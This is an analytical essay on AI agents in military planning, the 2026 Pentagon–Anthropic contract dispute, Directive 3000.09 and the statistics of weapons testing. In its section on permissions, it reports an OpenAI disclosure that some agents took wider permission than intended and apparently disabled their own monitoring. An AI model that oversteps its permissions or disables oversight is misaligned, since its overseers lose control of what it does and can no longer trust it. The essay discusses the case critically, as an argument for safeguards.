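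Intelligent Ship produced no figures comparable to 97 and 48 per cent. Its tests with military advisers were qualitative and examined trust, ease of use and situational awareness. Tate and Cooke acknowledge that the experiments did not use realistic data, so the tests could not show how the agents and operators would cope with the noise and gaps of real sensors. Stale and missing IFF replies, which are examples of such problems, confused the crew of the Gettysburg.

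## General-purpose AI models and agents in military staffs

The tools in the Air Force's battle-planning experiments each had one job, such as matching weapons to a target, but a staff officer can give an AI agent based on a large language model many different jobs. The officer gives the order in ordinary language, and the agent plans its own steps and uses other software to carry them out. CSIAC's *Agentic AI Strategic Adoption in the DoD* (2025), a research summary for the Pentagon, describes agents as able to make decisions and act "with minimal human intervention".

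An agent works in a loop. The model writes the next step, which is often a command to another program, such as a database query. The software around the model runs the command and adds the result to the model's input. This repeats until the model produces an answer or the software stops the loop.

A commander might tell an agent to keep two gun batteries firing through tomorrow's attack. The agent might look up the batteries' positions, check which shells fit their guns, get travel times from a route planner and draft orders for the trucks. If a battery has moved, the agent may well send the shells to the new position though nobody told it to, because the text that language models learn from includes a great deal about what deliveries are for. Patriot's software in 2003 could not represent why a director wanted the launchers ready, whereas an agent can at least take the reason as input. It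 therefore seems able to receive commander's intent directly.

The agent's steps still depend on a guess about what the commander wants. A read-back like Sherman's would expose some wrong guesses, but it is weaker evidence from a language model than from a general, because a model can paraphrase an order well even when its later steps don't fit the paraphrase. A better test is to ask the agent what it would do in particular cases, such as a road full of refugees or a cancelled attack, and then simulate those cases to see whether it does what it said.

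Limits on an agent's actions need a separate program to enforce them. Engineers can program an underwater vehicle to discard forbidden actions before it compares the rest. But when an agent's order includes "no truck uses the town bridge", that limit is only part of the text the model works from, and the model will usually, but not always, follow it. A separate program that rejects every route over the bridge guarantees that the limit is kept, as long as its map is right.

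### What US commands used and built in 2026

The Pentagon began using Claude, a general-purpose model from the American company Anthropic, in 2024. By February 2026 it was using Claude for intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations, according to *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive.

The Pentagon's most ambitious agent project is Agent Network, which it is developing with its Pacific, Southern and European commands. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". The main contractors include Palantir, which also builds the Maven Smart System, and a newer company, Lumbra.

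The announcement promises that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets", but the agents choose what to show. If they find 40 possible targets and present three, the commander never considers the other 37. The time in seconds also measures only how fast the options appear. The U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* describes a similar aim for the Army's own command software, which is human decisions "at machine speed". But people don't read or think any faster because the options arrived sooner. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate* that critics at a September hearing in Washington warned that AI targeting may outpace human checking.

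Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* cites a more basic doubt from Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token (a word or part of a word) it produces. Sikka argues that a model is bound to make errors on problems that need more computation than this limit allows.

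This is a stronger objection to a model working alone than to an agent. Finding the shortest route through 15 depots means choosing among about 1.3 trillion possible orders. A model that just writes down a route is guessing, but an agent can pass the problem to an optimisation program that solves it. The agent could still pose the wrong problem. If it omitted a road closure, for example, the program could return a route that uses the closed road.

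The Defense Innovation Unit's Thunderforge programme uses agents for planning at the Pacific and European commands. Independent testers found that planning teams finished their mission analysis 36 per cent faster with agents, and that their work was at least as good as that of control groups, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). A ten-hour analysis would then take between 6.4 and 7.4 hours, depending on how the testers calculated the percentage. This is a much smaller gain than the DASH experiments reported, but it may be more informative because it compares people who have the software with people who don't. The main weakness is that the figure comes from publicity for an e-book by Scale AI, which builds agents for Thunderforge, and the publicity doesn't identify the testers or give the number of teams.

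Defense One's *Startup debuts agentic AI assistant for war* (2026) describes a smaller agent, WarClaw, which former operators trained on military tasks for the start-up Edgerunner AI. WarClaw is part of a trend towards custom models that give users more control than the best-known ones. Many Pentagon offices are also letting staff build their own agents. An intelligence security official welcomed this but told Defense One that governing all of those agents would be nearly impossible.

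A rough calculation supports the official. If 1,000 agents each take 200 actions a day, and each reviewer checks one action a minute for eight hours, the Pentagon would need 417 reviewers to check everything. If only one action in 100 sends a message or changes a record outside the agent's own workspace, five reviewers could check all of those. Human oversight is feasible only if software can reliably identify the few actions that matter.

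### Doctrine, training and permissions

The Air Force's plans depend on airmen trusting AI agents. Tucker (2026) reports in *Will airmen trust AI?* that making leaders and operators comfortable with the agents will require new doctrine, training and permissions.

Doctrine would have to specify which decisions an agent may prepare and which officer is responsible for the result. *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields* (Stassis, 2026) describes a RAND proposal for short training certificates that people collect over a career. Since Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that a little knowledge can increase reliance on AI, a first certificate should include practice at catching an agent's mistakes.

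Permissions matter most when an agent misjudges what its order covers. The table applies four kinds of permission to an agent ordered to "keep the fuel picture current".

| Permission | Intended use | If the agent reads the order too broadly |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Search fuel records and messages | It uses data the officer did not mean it to use |
| Draft | Write a delivery plan for approval | The officer can reject the plan |
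| Send | Pass an approved plan to a truck company | Soldiers may act on an unapproved plan before anyone notices |
| Change | Enter a confirmed delivery | It "corrects" a depot's stock, and later plans rely on the new figure |

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had interpreted routine instructions as giving them wider permission than anyone intended, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. Commander's intent leaves gaps for subordinates to fill, so an agent acting on it would have many chances to make this mistake. A lieutenant given a fuel order would know that the depot's records belong to the depot. An agent might not take that into account, and if its system permissions let it change the records, only the wording of the order would stop it from doing so.

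The disclosure is a good reason to enforce limits through permissions and monitoring that the agent cannot alter. It does not establish how often such failures occur, because it describes a few known cases without the number of tasks in which nothing went wrong. It also does not show that military agents with different training and access would behave the same way, or that commanders should return to detailed orders. Detailed orders also have gaps, and an agent that has not been told the purpose of its task has less information for deciding what to do when it reaches one.

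### The dispute over Anthropic's limits

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon that ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth met Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the new wording. Amodei refused on 26 February, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk.

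**Reliability.** Amodei argued that today's leading models are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", which he defined as weapons that select and engage targets with no human in the loop. He accepted partially autonomous weapons, thought fully autonomous ones might one day be vital for defence, and said the Pentagon had turned down an offer of joint research to make the models more reliable.

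His statement contains no test results. But the claim is plausible, since Patriot's far narrower software mistook friendly aircraft for missiles, and nobody has published evidence that a language model would do better. The Pentagon offered no evidence of reliability either, and its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, argued that some mistakes matter less than others. In SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, he calls an automatic shot at a hypersonic missile low-risk because it happens in space. He is right that a weapon needs to be more reliable when its errors do more harm. But his example is riskier than he suggests if the software might mistake another country's satellite launch for a missile.

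Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. That sounds close to Amodei's position, and Fortune (2026) suggests that the dispute could depend on how each side defines "autonomous". With a Patriot in automatic mode, for example, one side could say that the operator is involved, and the other that the operator has too little time for that involvement to matter.

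The two sides also disagree about how Amodei answered when Michael asked him whether the military could use Claude to stop missiles heading for the United States. A defence official summarised the answer as "You could call us and we'd work it out". Anthropic called this "patently false" and said that every version of the contract it had proposed allowed missile defence. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) dates the exchange to early December 2025, while *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) places it in January.

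Michael's own later account partly supports the company. He told a podcast that Anthropic offered an exception when he raised the hypersonic missile, and another for drone swarms. This suggests that Anthropic was probably not refusing to help with missile defence by the end of the talks, though it does not settle what Amodei said at the meeting.

Michael told Pirate Wires that AI might have to tell a warhead from a decoy and choose a weapon within 90 seconds. This was also an odd example for Claude, because a purpose-built program working directly on sensor data would be a more natural choice than a general-purpose language model. Claude is better suited to the planning and analysis that Anthropic already allowed.

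Michael objected mainly to having any exceptions, because he could not predict everything the military might use AI for over the next 20 years. Armies use commander's intent for the same reason. The Pentagon wanted a general rule, with its own officials judging each new case, while Anthropic wanted two fixed limits, which would have required the Pentagon to go back to the company whenever a new use crossed one of them.

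Both sides agreed that companies should not direct military operations. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon "makes military decisions" and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. AFPI, a think tank that supported the government in court, replied that a company embedded in military systems cannot keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

A contract limit works somewhat like a veto, though the Pentagon knew about it when it signed. Anthropic's case is stronger if the limit is seen as a manufacturer's warning. A bridge builder who states a maximum load is giving commanders a figure they should want to know, not claiming command over their trucks. But a load limit normally comes with test data, and users can exceed it at their own risk.

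Anthropic keeps changing its models after it sells access to them, which gives the Pentagon a further reason for concern. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as writing that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" the company might alter Claude to stop it doing work the Pentagon considered authorised. Google, OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms, but their updates could also change a model's behaviour, even by accident. Their agreement to allow every lawful use does not make their models reliable for any particular use, so the Pentagon still needs its own tests and formal approval rules.

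Amodei called the Pentagon's threats contradictory because one treated Claude as a security risk and another, to force the company to supply it, treated Claude as essential. Claude could be both, since depending on a supplier you distrust is a risk. That is a good reason to change supplier, but a weaker one for the wider penalties that followed. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said the solution was to cancel the contract, according to a Washington Post report republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer.

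The courts have split so far. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California blocked one designation, which she found to be "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026). Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's record of justification "slim". On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law, so the Pentagon can keep removing Claude.

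Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, 2026). A ruling could restore Claude to military systems or keep it out, but it would not settle whether a language model can safely control a weapon, because the case concerns what the government may do to a supplier.

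### Humans as handlers

If an agent's behaviour remains partly unpredictable, somebody has to know the agent well enough to notice when it is going wrong. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes that people who work with opaque, autonomous systems in war and medicine begin by treating them somewhat like working dogs, with the person as "handler" instead of user. In a headquarters, this would mean pairing one officer with one agent through long joint training, and making that officer answerable for what the agent does.

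Wood defines AI as software that adapts despite lacking full knowledge and resources, so some of its behaviour will always be hard to predict, and a rulebook cannot cover all of it. A list of dos and don'ts may be enough for a harmless product, but soldiers often have to decide quickly with nobody to ask. A dog handler learns from experience which scents confuse a particular dog and when it is too tired to search. An officer could similarly learn from working with an agent that it tends to ignore the weather or rely on old stock figures.

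Wood also distinguishes trust in a system's performance (whether it is capable and reliable) from moral trust (whether it is sincere and ethical), drawing on research by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman. One targeting system might find enemy vehicles reliably but never check for civilians nearby, while another might strike less often because its designers built in restraint. Which one deserves trust depends on the mission, and a handler who knows only their hit rates would miss the difference.

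The idea is hardest to apply when models are updated often. A dog changes slowly and its handler sees it happen, but a company can replace the model behind an agent overnight without changing the interface. If an officer needs four weeks of practice after each update to learn the new version's behaviour, the officer will know the current version well for only part of the time.

| Time between updates | Share of time the officer knows the current version |
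|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 33% |
| 12 weeks | 67% |
| 26 weeks | 85% |
| 52 weeks | 92% |

The Pentagon's break with Anthropic was a more drastic change than any update. On 6 March officials ordered the removal of Claude within 180 days, by 2 September. On 11 September Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the transfer of classified work was nearly complete. Staff who had spent two years learning where Claude went wrong had to learn the errors of different models, though they kept general skills such as writing clear orders and checking sources.

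Software also has an advantage over a dog, because testers can run a new version on hundreds of old problems overnight. Suppose an officer has saved 500 difficult cases and the new version handles 40 of them differently. At ten minutes each, studying those 40 takes less than seven hours, compared with 83 hours for all 500. This would shorten the four weeks considerably, but it would not reveal new faults in situations the saved cases don't cover.

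Long experience may also make people trust an agent more without making them better at catching its errors. The students who chose between uncrewed vehicles still accepted bad advice despite regular feedback. Armies would have to leave officers in the same post for longer, which the US Army failed to do with its Patriot crews. Assigning one handler to each agent would also be hard in offices where staff can build as many agents as they like.

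Wood wants people eventually to see these systems as collaborators. That would weaken one of the proposal's best features, the handler's clear responsibility for the dog, because collaborators usually share the blame. Even a handler can fairly be held responsible only for a system whose changes the military controls. A unit that adopts the idea should therefore be able to keep a tested version until its officers have practised with the next one. The drawback is that the unit will sometimes use an older model with known faults when a better one is available.

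## Rules and tests for approving military AI

A unit that keeps a tested model until its officers have practised with the next one needs a way to decide when the new version is ready. For American weapons, much of the guidance is in Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense first issued in 2012. The latest public version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers the design, purchase, testing and use of weapons with autonomous functions, but not software that plans deliveries or unarmed vehicles.

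### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, even if the operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has chosen. For example, a missile sent against four particular tanks is semi-autonomous, but it would be autonomous if it were sent to find any tank of a certain model.

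Weapons of both kinds must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", wording that Scharre (2023) notes in an annotated copy of the directive has not changed since 2012. A commander can exercise this judgement beforehand, through the limits set for the weapon, as missile defence requires, so a person need not approve each shot. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, explains that the directive never required a "human in the loop", and Lawfare adds that it prohibits no type of system. But testers cannot measure "appropriate", and the directive does not specify whether ten seconds in front of a missile symbol would be enough.

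Other requirements are easier to check. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get the operator's input. Its display must show the system's status and make clear which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take by itself. Such a display might have warned the Patriot director in 2003 that readying the launchers would fire them.

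The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The research chief must also approve development, and the acquisition chief must also approve fielding. Before fielding, the officials verify that testers have tried the weapon under realistic conditions, including against enemy countermeasures, that operators have adequate training, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. They also check that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

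Several kinds of weapon need testing but not this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if their targets are equipment and not people
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles in the same way
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment

Patriot's automatic mode appears to fit the exemption from senior review for weapons that defend bases. The exemption is understandable because an incoming missile has nobody aboard. However, it depends on the weapon's intended target, not what it might hit by mistake. Senior officials would therefore not have to review the kind of weapon that killed friendly airmen in 2003.

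Human Rights Watch (2023) also criticises the deputy defense secretary's power to waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". It cites a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. The Pentagon has disclosed little since then, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the review has ever stopped a weapon or forced a design change.

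Even the definitions of autonomous weapons are disputed. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* argues that many existing weapons fit more than one definition, depending on their operating mode. The directive partly addresses this by requiring senior review for any weapon with an autonomous mode, unless an exemption applies. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions instead of replacing them.

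### The 2026 order to revise it

On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and told it to review the directive every year. As of early December no updated text appears to be public, though the Pentagon may have issued one without releasing it. The 2023 version is therefore the best available guide to the rules, but it may no longer be in force.

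Congress could make some of the rules harder to change by writing them into law. A president can order officials to rewrite a directive within three months, but changing a law takes a vote in Congress. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a defence bill that would do this for parts of the directive's testing procedures. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* covers a Senate panel's approval of its own provisions.

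### Supply software and unarmed vehicles

Directive 3000.09 does not cover AI logistics planners, because they are not weapon systems. It also excludes unarmed vehicles, such as a UUV that only surveys the seabed or a driverless supply truck. An earlier version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), excluded unarmed vehicles without crews.

In December 2024 the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, issued a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, DoDM 5000.101. The manual is not limited to weapons, but it applies to programmes that the office oversees, which are unlikely to include a tool that Transcom's engineers write in 24 hours.

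Britain's Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (November 2024), covers AI across the defence ministry, including planning and office software, rather than only AI in weapons. The ministry's main branches must each appoint a senior officer for responsible AI. Project teams assess the ethical and safety risks, with stricter checks where the risk is higher.

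| Rule | Weapon that picks its own targets | AI logistics planner | Unarmed survey UUV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Yes, with senior review unless exempt | No | No |
| US operational test manual | If DOT&E oversees it | If DOT&E oversees it | If DOT&E oversees it |
| White House memorandum of 2026 | If it uses AI | Yes | If it uses AI |
| JSP 936, for British systems | If it uses AI | Yes | If it uses AI |

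The White House memorandum requires testing for every AI system that national security agencies adopt, but the requirement is not very demanding so far because it leaves the methods to later guidance.

The British approach is better suited to harm caused by systems that are not weapons. An AI planner that sends shells of the wrong calibre can leave soldiers without artillery, yet no senior American official has to approve the planner. The American approach makes assessment more independent, because DOT&E is separate from the offices that develop and buy a system. Under JSP 936, much of the assessment falls to the organisation that wants to use the system.

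It is unclear how the directive applies to some systems. It excludes mines and unarmed vehicles, but an Orca that decides where to release its mines is neither. Agent Network's developers could argue that software that suggests targets to military staff is not part of a weapon, although the directive covers weapons that use autonomy to point out targets to operators. Golden Dome's interceptors might qualify for the exemption for defending "installations", but that word does not usually describe a whole country.

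### How many successful trials are enough

The directive requires the military to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" but does not give a number. Suppose a commander allows a system to fail in no more than 1 per cent of missions, and testers want to show that it meets this limit by running trials without a failure.

If the system fails with probability *p* in each trial, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers want this chance to be no more than 5 per cent, so that a system as bad as *p* would rarely pass by luck. Solving for *n* gives

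*n* ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

For *p* = 0.01, this is 298.1, so testers need 299 trials.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, all successful | Time at five trials per working day |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 12 days |
| 1% | 299 | 12 weeks |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | About 2.3 years |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | About 23 years |

The number of trials needed is roughly three divided by the failure rate, so demonstrating a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many trials. A test can allow one failure, but the testers then need 473 trials instead of 299 to support the same claim. They should set the number of trials and allowed failures beforehand, because a team that keeps testing until the figures look good will eventually approve some bad systems.

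Good systems can also fail such a test. A system with a true failure rate of one in 1,000 missions, a tenth of the rate allowed, still has a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 299 trials.

Air defence can need far more testing than live trials can provide, as Patriot shows. Under the simple model of the 2003 war, keeping false alarms to 1 per cent of all missile alarms would have meant no more than about one false alarm per 450,000 friendly sorties. To demonstrate that rate, testers would need about 1.35 million friendly sorties without an error, 33 times as many as the coalition flew in the war.

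The formula also assumes that trial conditions resemble wartime conditions. Suppose testers try a vehicle only in clear air, where it fails in 1 per cent of missions, but it fails in 15 per cent of missions in smoke. If a fifth of its wartime missions are in smoke and the rest are in clear air, it will fail in 3.8 per cent of them. More trials in clear air would measure the 1 per cent rate more precisely but would not show the higher wartime rate.

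The software must also stay the same throughout the trials. If engineers correct a fault after trial 200, the first 200 trials tested an earlier version. Some of that evidence will still be useful, but the formula cannot determine how much.

Finally, the test crews must be typical. American law already defines an operational test as one carried out under realistic combat conditions by "typical military users". A crew of instructors might catch 80 per cent of the software's errors and an ordinary crew only 40 per cent. The ordinary crew would then miss three times as many errors, so if a test with instructors showed a failure rate of at most 1 per cent, the ordinary crew's rate could be as high as 3 per cent.

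### Staged release and the crew

One way to test a crew and its software together is to release the software in stages. At first, it might run beside the existing method without affecting anything. Next, it proposes actions and the crew approves each one. Later, it acts by itself in a small area while the crew supervises. The software moves to the next stage only after meeting a standard set in advance, and it goes back a stage if something goes wrong. The directive's separate approvals for development and fielding are a crude version of this staged release.

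Staged release lets real crews find problems while mistakes still do little harm, but results from one stage can be a poor predictor of results in the next. Suppose software proposes 1,000 actions and ten are wrong. If the crew must approve each action and rejects eight of the wrong ones, two go ahead. Under supervisory control, the same crew may have time to stop only three, so seven go ahead, more than three times as many with the same software.

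Testers can reduce this problem by counting wrong proposals as well as wrong actions. They also need to measure how quickly the crew intervenes. Even then, a quiet first stage may contain none of the rare events that matter most, such as a friendly jet with a failed transponder approaching during an attack.

### Safety cases and software updates

The directive requires fresh tests after a system changes, to confirm that its critical safety features still work. A weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, mission, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those covered by the earlier approval. This is sensible, but someone has to decide what counts as substantial. A small change to a classifier's training data can change how it classifies a few rare aircraft without changing its average score.

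Updates are also becoming more frequent. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for new commercial models to reach users within 30 days of their public release. Five trials per working day would allow about 105 trials in that time. Even if all of them succeeded, the failure rate could be as high as 2.8 per cent. AI may also speed up changes to other software, since Pentagon guidance on AI-assisted development took effect on 8 September (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*).

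NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. This also addresses part of the Pentagon's complaint about limits set by AI suppliers. Even when testers know about an update, they still have to work out which earlier test results it has made obsolete.

A safety case can help with that. It is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. Britain has long required safety cases for military equipment. An invented one for a fuel-planning tool might look like this:

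| Claim | Evidence | What would make the evidence out of date |
|---|---|---|
| The tool reads delivery messages correctly | Results on 3,000 real messages | A new model or message format |
| It calculates the remaining fuel correctly | Tests of the calculator | A change to the calculator |
| Staff notice a wrong figure in time | A trial with planted errors | New staff or a new display |
| Airfields report their true stock | Spot checks of fuel gauges | Damage to gauges or weeks without checks |

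If the supplier replaces the language model, testers can see that the first claim needs new evidence and the second does not. They should also review the third claim, because the new model may make errors that are harder to notice.

People usually write a safety case to reach a conclusion they already believe, which is its weakness. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. Its safety case, completed the year before, was supposed to identify such dangers. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case was riddled with errors, and that the people responsible had treated it as paperwork because they assumed an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway. A safety case is therefore much more useful if somebody outside the project has the time and authority to challenge it.

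### Run-time limits for unfamiliar conditions

No test covers every condition, so engineers also build in run-time limits. A separate, simpler program monitors the system and takes over, stops it or alerts a person when it crosses a boundary. American F-16s have carried such a program since 2014, and it has saved more than ten pilots. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain, and if a crash is imminent and the pilot doesn't react, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls it up.

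This works because the danger is easy to define. Position, height and speed are enough to predict a collision with a hill, and the correct response is nearly always to climb. Limiting where or when a weapon can attack is similarly practical, and the directive's rule that attacks stay within the intended area and period almost requires such a limit.

Many unfamiliar conditions do not cross any boundary the program can measure. The Tornado in 2003 was in airspace where Patriot was allowed to fire, so a monitor that checked only the area and time would have let the launch go ahead. Engineers can add a check for unusual sensor data, but they then have to set a limit for it. A strict limit will stop the system so often in ordinary bad weather that crews may switch the monitor off, but loosening it means the monitor will miss some of the conditions it is meant to catch.

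The response can be wrong as well, as when a supply robot near the front stops in the open because its cameras have failed.

### Simulating an enemy who adapts

Directive 3000.09 calls for testing against "adaptive adversaries". Live trials against a skilled opponent are slow and expensive, so testers run most of the engagements in simulation. They then repeat a small sample live and compare the results. If the results agree, the testers have some reason to rely on the simulation for cases they cannot test live.

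Simulation can provide 2,995 trials overnight, or a million. That removes the uncertainty of a small sample, but not the uncertainty about whether the simulation is right. If testers repeat 20 randomly chosen engagements live and the simulation predicts all 20 correctly, the zero-failure formula shows that it could still be wrong in up to 14 per cent of similar cases. With that much possible error, a failure rate of 0.1 per cent from a million simulated runs would mean little.

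Live tests also take place before the enemy has responded to the system. For example, Russia's new Starlink jammers might have made a Ukrainian ground robot's spring 2026 communications tests out of date by autumn. Testers can ask an independent team to invent countermeasures, and reward it for making the system fail. This will find weaknesses that the developers missed, but the team may not think of what the enemy will do, partly because it usually has only weeks to work and the enemy has years.

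A military should therefore keep testing after fielding, using data from operations. The directive requires such monitoring and also calls for an assessment of whether engineers can reprogram a weapon quickly. These aims are in tension because each quick correction in response to the enemy produces software with less evidence behind it.

### Fewer testers and faster fielding

This work needs people, but in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year and said that an internal review had found redundant work. Some duplication is plausible, since the services run their own tests, but they also want their programmes to succeed, which may make those tests less impartial.

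The cut came just before the Pentagon began to ask for more AI, sooner. In its January 2026 strategy, the Pentagon set out to create an "AI-first" force, argued that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment, and provided for officials to waive requirements not set by law. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) presents NSPM-11 as a similar shift away from putting governance first. The Pentagon is also creating an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone programmes. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is due to begin initial operations by 1 October 2027.

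Supporters of faster approval make the serious argument that soldiers also die while they wait for equipment. The six killed at Port Shuaiba had no adequate defence against a drone. A spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force said it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). A weapon that works 80 per cent of the time can be much better than none, and some faults will appear only once soldiers use it.

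That argument supports simpler purchasing more than it supports weaker safety reviews. A supervised gun that protects a base from drones already appears to be exempt from senior review, and the deputy defense secretary can waive the review for other weapons in an emergency. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo aimed at lengthy approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons. Officials could shorten those approvals without changing what testers must show about friendly aircraft.

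Critics focus on the harm a rushed weapon might do to its own side. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth in June that a rushed revision of the directive could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. Gallego added that an accident could lead an ally to deny the United States access to its bases or airspace, which would give an enemy a reason to cause one by deceiving the software. This is a strong reply because it treats safety as a military interest as well as a moral one. For example, a counter-drone weapon that shoots down a host country's helicopter could leave the base less protected than before.

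The Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* calls for protections in the 2027 defence bill. Some evidence suggests that internal guidelines are not enough. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that a congressional watchdog found in October that Pentagon projects do not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines. This does not prove that the projects are unsafe, but it weakens any assurance based on the guidelines' existence.

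NSPM-11 orders agencies to remove barriers to rapid deployment, but it also orders standard test methods within 120 days and a plan for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. It is therefore less one-sided than either camp suggests. A shared test range could both speed up approval and improve the evidence. But it would need staff, and the Pentagon has just halved the office with the most experience of independent testing.

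### Accidents that begin in procurement

*Machine Failing*, Ding's 2024 article in the *Texas National Security Review*, argues that more testing may still come too late if developers settled the important design choices years earlier. Armed forces traditionally fix a system's requirements at the start, and the contractor that builds it has little contact with its future users. By the time users discover a confusing display or an unreliable classification, changing the software is slow and expensive, so the military tells crews to work around the fault. When a crew fails to do so under pressure, investigators look first at the person who last touched the controls.

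Besides the Vincennes and the Patriot shootdowns, Ding discusses the 2017 collision between the destroyer USS John S. McCain and a tanker near Singapore, which killed ten sailors. The destroyer had touchscreen controls that could move steering from one console to another. During a change of stations, steering moved without the crew realising, and the helmsman reported losing control. Because the on-screen throttles were not linked, a sailor then slowed only one of the two propellers, which turned the ship further towards the tanker. The captain later pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty.

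The Navy later decided to put physical throttles back on its destroyers after crews said they preferred them. This supports Ding's argument, since the Navy could have asked the same sailors before it bought the touchscreens. But the National Transportation Safety Board named the main cause as the Navy's weak oversight, which had led to poor training and procedures, and listed the steering mode as a contributing factor. A better-trained crew might have avoided the collision even with the touchscreens.

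If Ding is right, somebody should usually have known about the fault before the accident. The Patriot case fits, because the Army knew that the system misclassified tracks. The Gettysburg case fits too, because the cruiser deployed with known faults in all three of its main ways to recognise friendly aircraft. Ding could not have picked that case to suit the theory, since the Navy released its findings only in December 2025.

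The theory, like Hawley's account of Patriot, is less useful for explaining why an accident happens to one crew and not another. Other ships reportedly had the same IFF fault as the Gettysburg without shooting down an American jet. Slow procurement put many crews at risk, and decisions aboard the Gettysburg and in the strike group led to the shootdown.

Most of Ding's cases are also accidents, with the Kabul airlift as the main contrast, so it is hard to tell how often the same kind of procurement causes no trouble. A better test would compare many systems, some developed with their users and some without, and count serious faults per thousand hours of use, whether or not anyone was hurt.

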